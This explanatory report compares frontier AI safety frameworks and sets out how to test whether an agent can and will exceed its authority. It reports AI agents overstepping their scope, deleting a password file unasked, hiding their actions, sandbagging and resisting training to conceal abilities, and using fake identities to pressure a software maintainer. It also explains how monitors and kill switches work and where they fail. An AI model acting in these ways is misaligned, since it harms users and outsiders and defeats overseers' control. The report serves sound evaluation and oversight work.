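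OpenAI based its safeguards on what Astra might be able to do. It restricted the model's network and tool access and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and alert security staff to interrupt risky activity.

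The phrase "cannot rule out" means that uncertainty about a dangerous capability is enough to justify precautions. OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra had the capability, which it did by 1 September. *Path to Astra* identifies Astra as the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It states that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Because of that finding, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release but did not withhold the model.

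Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In this report's terms, it overstepped, and OpenAI judged that it did so too often to be released.

The developer released an extremely capable model with extra safeguards but kept its successor internal because of the successor's behaviour. These decisions can look inconsistent if capability is supposed to determine the safeguards. They fit together better if behaviour tests are part of showing that a model meets the safety requirement. A model at the Critical level needs a convincing case that it won't cause severe harm by itself. Poor results on staying within scope undermine the claim of instruction alignment, so the case has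 to rest on monitoring and restricted access, which are hard to guarantee once customers are using the model widely. This is an interpretation, since the framework sets no threshold for such behaviour and does not say what should follow when a model fails.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller case, which involved limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI tightened supervision in response to the model's bad behaviour, without any new finding about its capability. OpenAI is particularly worried about long tasks because a persistent model gets more opportunities to take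 unwanted actions.

### A rewrite, and more weight on behaviour

On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says this was because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that the company had once only imagined. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. It was still using the old ratings on 5 November, when it released a Critical-rated security model to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports.

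OpenAI's practice moved ahead of its safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing, according to The Next Web. It checks the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in the summer. A model's capability level again determines whether the monitoring is required, but the monitoring collects evidence of behaviour.

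In September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents, so past behaviour would be a factor in whether training may continue.

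OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safety measures by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's safeguards. Training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet and have several further layers of isolation. A "Control Room" can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this switch into the systems that run the models, so each research project does not need its own. The arrangement resembles live monitoring with the power to stop (G3), provided that somebody notices the problem and gives the order.

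When a model moves into internal use, OpenAI's staff can give it more access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with system protections and live monitoring. It watches especially for models that bypass security limits or send sensitive data where they shouldn't.

This order means that the company relies most on the model's good behaviour when misbehaviour could do the most damage. A developer probably cannot avoid that entirely, because a completely isolated model is not much use. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models. But relying on good behaviour at that stage requires stronger evidence for it.

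OpenAI is trying to strengthen that evidence in two ways. Its *How we measure alignment*, from December, describes tests of whether agents exceed their permissions, take destructive actions or get around explicit refusals. The company also tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change a run.

Developers can also bring in outside evaluators. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims. Three concern propensity: that training did not reward subversion (covert work against the developer's intentions), that strong tests do not bring it out, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion. Without that ability,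 the other three claims would be hard to believe, because a model that could plan without leaving any trace might pass every test of its behaviour.

### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, also uses capability thresholds, including one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. One critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, says in a list that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the third version of the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. On his reading, the process no longer ends in an automatic halt, so a great deal depends on the quality of Anthropic's reasoning.

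Anthropic sets out that reasoning in periodic Risk Reports. The second covers February to July, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

For that risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims instead of setting a single threshold. In these claims, it distinguishes known misalignment, which somebody has already seen, from unknown misalignment. It also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones.

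| Claim | What Anthropic argues | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Propensity and its consequences |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Propensity |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Propensity and its consequences |
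| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Mitigation |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Mitigation |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about | Completeness of the argument |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | People's actions as well as the model's |

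The claims combine to give the total risk, which is roughly the sum of the risks from each kind of misalignment. Each of those risks is the probability that the misalignment is present, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the probability that the safeguards fail. Nobody disputes that known misalignment is present, so for that kind the argument depends on the harm being small (claim 2) or on safeguards catching it (claim 5).

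For unknown pervasive misalignment, the argument relies mainly on claim 3. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards here and uses the words "somewhat likely". In a hypothetical case, safeguards might fail one time in ten against context-dependent misalignment and four times in ten against pervasive misalignment. If both would do the same harm, pervasive misalignment would have to be at most a quarter as likely as context-dependent misalignment to add no more risk. A developer with weaker safeguards against one kind of misalignment therefore needs stronger propensity evidence that it is unlikely.

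Anthropic draws that evidence from four sources. Its earlier models and its experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially give some reassurance about the new models. It also examines the training the new models received and tests the models themselves in an alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment resembles the maintenance agent's 1,000 tasks. Anthropic uses the other three to judge whether anything in a model's origin would give it bad tendencies, which matters most when the model might behave well only because it recognises a test.

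None of the four lines of evidence is strong by itself. Anthropic concludes from its training experiments, and separately from its study of the particular training, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". It concludes "very unlikely" only by combining all four lines. This is reasonable if the lines can fail independently, but less so if one mistake could undermine several of them. For instance, a type of misalignment that no current test can detect would also have gone unnoticed in the earlier models.

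Claim 1 is the only one purely about capability, and it supports most of the others. A covert capability is, roughly, skill at doing something harmful without being noticed. If a model had a lot of this skill, a clean alignment assessment would be weak evidence of alignment, and monitors would miss much of what they are meant to catch. Claims 3, 5 and 6 would therefore all be weaker.

In an earlier risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explicitly used capability evidence to judge how far it could trust propensity evidence. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen previous versions actively hide what they were doing. It still did not think this tendency implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm, partly because the model's ability to deceive did not reach a level that would invalidate the propensity evidence.

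The manager of the maintenance agent has no such test yet. The 14 successes don't show whether the agent can break the rules undetected. The company could check how many of the 14 its ordinary logs would have revealed. If the logs would have revealed all of them, the low rate in normal work is easier to believe. If they would have revealed only half, the agent might have overstepped four or more times in normal work, instead of the two times recorded.

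The claims about mitigation also depend on how soon someone can intervene. Anthropic distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. Its safeguards include measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and human review of code changes, and automated monitoring after the fact. This monitoring corresponds to G1 or G2 and can limit a harm only if there is still time to undo it. Anthropic expects its safeguards to handle both kinds of threat inside the company. It is less confident about use by customers, where it thinks catastrophe is less likely but its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work.

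Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might notice more often that they are being tested. It also acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. A sudden change would weaken claim 3, because experience with earlier models is a good guide only if later models resemble them.

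### METR's reviews

METR, which evaluates AI systems' capabilities and risks, has reviewed two parts of the Risk Report. In a heading, Mowshowitz summarises METR's response as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process.

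Those terms limit how much a reviewer's agreement can prove. Reviewers who have only the developer's account can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the argument leaves something out, but they cannot rerun the alignment tests or look for oversteps the monitors missed. The review is therefore better evidence about claim 7, that Anthropic has considered enough possibilities, than about the rates behind claims 2 to 4.

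METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines the danger that models speed up AI research. METR had much more information than for its first review, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

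That finding separates whether a model has passed the capability threshold for extra care from how much risk it poses overall, two judgements that readers of a risk report may easily confuse. A model can pass the threshold and still pose little overall risk. If a company uses its judgement of overall risk to decide whether a model has passed the threshold, the threshold stops working as a warning. The August commentary describes a related weakness. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. The tests can therefore no longer show how far beyond the threshold a model is.

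### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind also begins with a capability, one close to Anthropic's claim 1. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of "instrumental reasoning" as warning signs of misalignment. A model reaches the first level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The definition does not depend on whether the model has shown any wish to do so.

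Google DeepMind's initial answer was to have an automated monitor check the model's reasoning for signs of such behaviour. This works as long as the reasoning is visible and reflects what the model is doing. A model that could reason effectively in ways a monitor cannot follow would reach the second level. Google DeepMind had no settled remedy for that level and described the work as continuing research. In September 2025 it extended the framework's treatment of misalignment to models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and applied its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of such models as well as to public releases.

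A model that reached either warning level would stay there even if it had no record of misbehavior. This keeps developers from trusting a model because it is good at appearing trustworthy. A model that often broke rules in clumsy, obvious ways would not reach the first level, though it might well cost an ordinary company more to use than a model that did.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives propensity a more equal place. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The capabilities include operating autonomously and evading human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The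 affordances include access to tools and the degree of human oversight.

A provider following these headings would have to record separately the maintenance agent's skill at merging, the two times it overstepped, and the key in the configuration file. This is an improvement on schemes that use one of these facts in place of the other two.

The Code requires providers to consider propensity when they analyse a risk, but not when they define the tiers used to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Providers normally define these tiers by capability, and may add propensities or other measures. They must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. If a capable model behaves well, the provider has to argue from its own framework that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the European Commission's AI Office can question the argument.

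OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as a way to meet the EU's code and a Californian law, and included loss of control among the risks it covers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in use and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can therefore apply two sets of criteria to the same model.

| Framework | Evidence that triggers safeguards | Evidence that can discharge the duty | What happens when capability is high and bad behaviour is rare |
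|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability thresholds; in practice during 2026, observed behaviour as well | Lack of autonomous ability, good behaviour, effective oversight or restricted access | The duty stands, and a committee judges whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy and Risk Report | Capability thresholds for some dangers; for misalignment, an overall assessment of risk | Limited covert ability, evidence of good tendencies, and safeguards, taken together | Rare misbehaviour counts for more if the model could not easily have hidden the rest |
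| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, and ability to accelerate AI research | Chiefly monitoring and other controls, reviewed in a safety case | The warning level stands whatever the record |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers based on capability, with propensity as an optional addition | An analysis of capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards, with a safety margin | The provider must justify accepting the risk, and the AI Office can question it |

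## Testing whether the agent can exceed its authority

Developers' tests for catastrophic abilities would not tell the manager of the invented maintenance agent whether it can merge its own code on the company's systems, so the company has to run a test of its own. It can do so in five steps:

1. List the oversteps that would matter.
2. List the tools and credentials that the agent will hold in service, and what it could reach with them.
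3. Elicit hard, which means making a serious effort to bring out the most the agent can do.
4. Repeat each attempt.
5. Record the result as an ability under stated conditions.

The three oversteps on the company's list might be merging a change, using a stored credential on one of its own systems, and using one on a supplier's system. Testers should report them separately, because the company could undo some more easily than others, and a single figure such as 14 in 20 would not show which ones the agent achieved.

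The test environment must match the list of tools and credentials. For instance, a copy of the code without its configuration files would leave out the key.

### What each elicitation choice changes

The simplest way to test whether an agent can exceed its authority is to tell it to try, for example by merging its own change. Giving it this goal ensures that it doesn't fail only because it never thought of merging the change, as it might in an ordinary maintenance task.

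Testers can also do part of the agent's work for it, for example by telling it which file holds the key. METR (2024), in its elicitation guidelines, lets testers supply general information, such as how the agent's tools work, but treats not knowing a task-specific fact as a real limitation. The company might reasonably test the agent both with and without the file's location, since an engineer could mention the file in a bug report.

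Better supporting software can greatly change a test's result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

Better prompts and tools do not always improve an agent's performance much. METR (2024) tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks. OpenAI's later training of the model had raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and computing added only another 8 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the tasks were general, and METR thought there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks, which were probably further from what OpenAI had trained for.

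Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples. METR asks for at least enough fine-tuning that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and keeps working towards a goal. How much more is appropriate depends partly on who else could fine-tune the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of a step to take if it plans to release a model's weights, because outsiders could then retrain the model. Outsiders cannot retrain the maintenance agent, so the company has less reason to fine-tune it, unless it suspects the agent is hiding an ability.

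The number of attempts matters because an agent may succeed only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a test with one attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, a test with five about 17%, and a test with ten about 3%. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day may get many chances to try something that works only once in 50 attempts.

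Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Testing with them on measures the system that will go into service, while testing with them off measures what the agent could do if they failed or somebody got round them. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a reason for doing this, which is that even people with few resources can often get round a model's refusals.

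A stranger could hide instructions for the maintenance agent in a bug report that it reads. The company should therefore test the agent with safeguards on and off and label each result accordingly. The record should also include the model version, the prompts, the tools, the credentials the agent could reach, the number of attempts and the date.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A single genuine success proves that the agent has the ability under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, since the agent can do at least this much and possibly more. Testers still have to rule out a faulty scoring program or an answer the model had memorised. This is easy for a merge, because they can look at the shared code.

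A failure shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not bring the ability out. They may have elicited it poorly, so METR asks them to read the record of every run that fell short and find out why. It distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Software crashes and ethical refusals both count.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult idea.
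- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on one task but may do harm on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of its computing budget.

Testers must correct spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They try to overcome real failures on practice tasks, but any that remain count as failures in the final score.

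Suppose the company's testers read the records of the maintenance agent's six failures. In three, the agent refused or stopped to ask for approval. In two, the test environment crashed. In one, the agent found the key but never worked out which system it opened. Under METR's rules, the first five failures are spurious. If the testers counted all five as successes, the agent's result would rise from 14 to 19 successes in 20 attempts. Rerunning the two attempts that crashed would be fairer than counting them as successes.

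A request for approval is treated as a fault in this test, even though the company wants the agent to ask, because the request is evidence about the agent's tendency and not about whether it could have merged. The company should not use those three runs to argue that the agent is incapable, but it can record them separately as restraint under pressure.

An agent may also fail on purpose, which is one form of sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that recognises a test of its hacking skills and deliberately does badly, so that its developers choose inadequate security measures. Fine-tuning on examples of success may reveal the hidden ability, but only if people can supply them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds more mundane reasons fine-tuning might fall short. A model may do better with methods no human would use than by copying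 human demonstrations, or it may need more examples than the testers have.

Reinforcement learning does not need examples, because it rewards whatever works. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies how a model could resist this kind of training too. A model that recognised what the training was for could avoid the actions that would earn a reward, leaving nothing to reinforce. So even if an agent still fails to exceed its authority after this training, that does not prove it is unable to.

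Testers can check whether their methods would uncover a hidden ability. METR suggests trying them on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers cannot recover an ability they know is there, they should put little trust in the failures they see in other tests. Sandbagging is a minor worry for the maintenance agent because it has already broken the rules 14 times, but it would be a serious worry if the agent had not broken them at all.

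### Adding a safety margin

Since a test can miss abilities, evaluators assume that an agent can do somewhat more than it did. METR's protocol of 2024 was an early attempt to do this with numbers. METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level 0 covering tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, multiplying by four each time. Testers averaged the agent's success rate within each level, added the averages to get a total L, and converted it into a "horizon" in hours:

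H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds every time at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels, and fails at every level above those. These success rates add up to a score of 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Testers would then raise the score to allow for better elicitation or a larger model, and compare the raised score with the thresholds for safeguards. If they expected better tools to add half a level, the horizon would double to about 3.4 hours. METR also wanted testers to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to improve it.

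METR called its elicitation guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It was willing to defend only one very cautious limit, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The most capable models have since exceeded that limit. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed a simulated attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

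Current practice relies more on strong elicitation and repeated testing than on a fixed margin. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires at least state-of-the-art methods, which should minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. This approach is sensible because nobody can reliably forecast how much the next tool will add, but it gives outsiders less to check than a stated margin would.

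The company didn't need an elaborate calculation to assume that the maintenance agent could merge. It should have assumed so even if the agent had succeeded in none of 20 trials with a working key within reach. Any change to the model, the tools or the credentials is a reason to repeat the test.

### AISI's evaluation of July 2026

Tests of an agent's maximum capability can give it the means to exceed its authority. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

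In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment.

As capability evidence, these runs show that an agent can sustain a deceptive plan over many steps and adapt when challenged. They don't show that it can get malicious code accepted, because the agent failed to do so. That failure offers little reassurance, since AISI judged that in several cases the agent failed only narrowly and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

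The runs also produced propensity evidence, which AISI had not set out to collect. AISI had asked the agents to solve a challenge and had never told them to deceive anybody. The agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the other 44.

Runs are a better denominator here than actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Even the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

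Several test conditions probably raised these rates. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit how they used the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

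It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real. In a diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), an agent appears to have wrongly believed that the public software project was connected to its task. If so, the agent was at least partly mistaken about where its task ended. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. These conditions explain how the agents reached outsiders and why nothing blocked them, but they don't explain as well why the agents used fake identities.

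The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep in ordinary use, when its filters are on and it has explicit rules to follow. It does show that the model sometimes oversteps without being told to.

A much lower rate can also mislead. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. The agents in those three had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Most of the others presumably had no such opportunity, so the comparison is weak evidence of which models behaved better.

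AISI now intends to justify each decision to grant internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. The company testing the maintenance agent could use dummy keys that open only copies of its systems. Its testers should also record any action they did not ask for. If they tell the agent to merge a change and it also deletes the merge log, the deletion is evidence of propensity, even though the test was designed to measure capability.

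### When every agent passes

The main objection to grading agents on capability alone is that, as models improve, nearly all agents pass the test, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Merging a change is far easier than those exercises. If the manager tested three agents and each merged its own change in 20 of 20 attempts, grading on capability alone would put all three under the same supervision, even if one overstepped every week in ordinary work and the others never did.

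The company would learn more from testing whether each agent can make an unauthorised merge without its monitor detecting it, since agents may well still differ in that ability, than from making its tests harder, which is how developers often respond to this problem. Harder tests would not help much here because an unauthorised merge does the same damage however easy it was.

A better reply to the objection is that deployments differ even when the models are the same. A test that includes the agent's tools and credentials can still distinguish a company that leaves a key within the agent's reach from one that does not, and the first company can change its result by removing that access.

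If the company withdrew the key and the agent's score then fell from 14 in 20 to 0 in 20, that failure would be much stronger evidence than most. Its cause would be known and would not depend on the agent's skill or on whether it was trying. The company could confirm the cause by checking that the agent's own account has no right to merge. It would also need to search for other keys, since a more able agent might find one the testers missed.

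Removing access works only if the agent can do its job without it. The company might later want the agent to merge routine repairs by itself but leave any change that customers would notice to an engineer. The agent would then need permission to merge, and an ordinary permission setting can't allow one kind of change and block the other. Any competent coding agent could then exceed its authority, so the manager would have to compare agents by how often they did.

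## Measuring how often the agent oversteps unprompted

If every candidate agent can merge its own code, the manager has to compare them by how often they do so without being asked. In our invented example, the company's maintenance agent overstepped twice in 1,000 ordinary tasks, a rate of 0.2%, but that rate depends on how many of the tasks gave it a chance to overstep. If only 40 of them put a working key within its reach, the rate per opportunity is 5%.

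A better test starts with a written statement of the agent's authority, detailed enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether an action fell outside it. The testers build tasks in which overstepping is possible and would help, but nobody asks the agent to do it. Each task needs a permitted way to finish, since otherwise the agent can only overstep or fail. The testers run each task many times, with and without a deadline and with the instructions worded in different ways. They score what the agent did by checking logs and comparing the files before and after, because the agent's own summary may leave out an overstep. They report a separate rate of overstepping for each condition.

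Researchers who followed versions of this procedure found rates from zero to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from how they built their tests.

### Two routes to the same result

In a test of tendency, an agent may overstep rarely only because it lacks the ability to do so more often. Suppose one agent finds a key it isn't allowed to use in 90% of tasks, and uses it 10% of the time when it does. It oversteps in 9% of tasks. A weaker agent finds the key in only 10% of tasks but uses it half the time when it does, so it oversteps in 5%. The weaker agent looks better behaved, although it is five times as likely to use a key it has found. If an upgrade let it find the key as often as the first agent, and it still used the key half the time, it would overstep in 45% of tasks.

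Testers can remove this effect by making both routes easy. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a task and two tools designed to be equally effective at completing it. One tool is acceptable, and the other uses a dangerous capability. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). The instructions warn the model against the harmful tool and describe the severe consequences of using it.

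Scale AI then applies pressure by making the acceptable tool keep returning errors and sending the model up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about, for example, a deadline, a financial loss or a threat to the model itself. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the harmful tool.

Without pressure, most of the safety-trained models scored close to zero. Under pressure, the 12 models averaged 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are little use for choosing an agent now. The effect of tool names is probably more lasting. When Scale AI gave the harmful tool a neutral name, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The tool did the same thing in both versions, which suggests that the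 model had relied partly on the alarming word.

A weakness of the design is that once the acceptable tool fails every time, the model can only use the harmful tool, keep trying or give up. The 46.9% rate therefore applies to models whose permitted tool has stopped working. This is useful because real systems break, but it does not show what the models would choose if both tools worked.

Scale AI also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general capability and its propensity score, and concluded that smarter models are not inherently safer. But with only 12 models, the estimate is so imprecise that the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

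The company could borrow the design by telling the maintenance agent where the key is, what it opens and how to ask an engineer for a merge. An engineer would answer promptly in half of the runs and not at all in the rest. Differences between agents would then reflect their choices much more than their skill at searching.

### When the instructions leave the limits unsaid

People seldom list everything an agent must not do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when they must work out the limits themselves. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products in the study deleted the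 file containing the passwords.

Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place on a preset list of sensitive locations. An intention that the agent never acts on doesn't count. This is close to the definition of an overstep. The hard part is applying "implicitly", because someone has to decide what a request to tidy up, for example, permits.

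Qu and colleagues first ran cautious, moderate and reckless scripts through each scenario to make sure it offered a real choice. They kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without setting off any traps and the reckless script set off more traps than the cautious one. They recorded both the commands that agents typed and each product's internal log, because agents can also read and edit files with built-in tools, without typing a command.

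The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues did about 7,500 runs with six base models in four products: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when that text was included and in 17.1% when it was left out.

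The p-value for that comparison was 0.00024. If every change was from good behaviour to bad, this corresponds to only about a dozen changed scenarios, so the 17.1% is rather approximate. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because removing the block raised the rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points on every base model that the products shared.

Qu and colleagues treat the block as a flaw in a test, because an agent that has it can match its actions to the text instead of inferring the limits. A company could take the same result as a reason to write the limits down, which takes little effort. But if the tests always state the limits, a low rate of overstepping is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when somebody forgets to state them. The company should therefore test the maintenance agent both with the ban on stored credentials written in its instructions and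 with the ban left out.

Without the block, some apparent oversteps may be disagreements about what the user meant. A second round of labelling on 50 runs agreed well with the automatic scoring (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The scoring rules caught every overstep in that sample.

### The same model in different software

The product around the model affected the rate of overstepping more than the model did. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let agents act freely by default, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. In OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, they overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for one Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. Changing the model within one product moved the rate by at most 15.9 percentage points.

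*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping group, also found that the software matters most, but found different software to be safest. It tested four products with five base models each, running each pairing 500 times. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. Rates ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The choice of product accounted for 56% of the variation between pairings, the choice of model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 23%.

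OpenHands was thus the most restrained product on one benchmark and part of the worst pairing on the other, and a buyer who had seen only one ranking would have had no reason to doubt it. The two benchmarks used different scenarios and models. *SNARE* also counts files that the agent adds or deletes unasked, which may include harmless clutter as well as damage.

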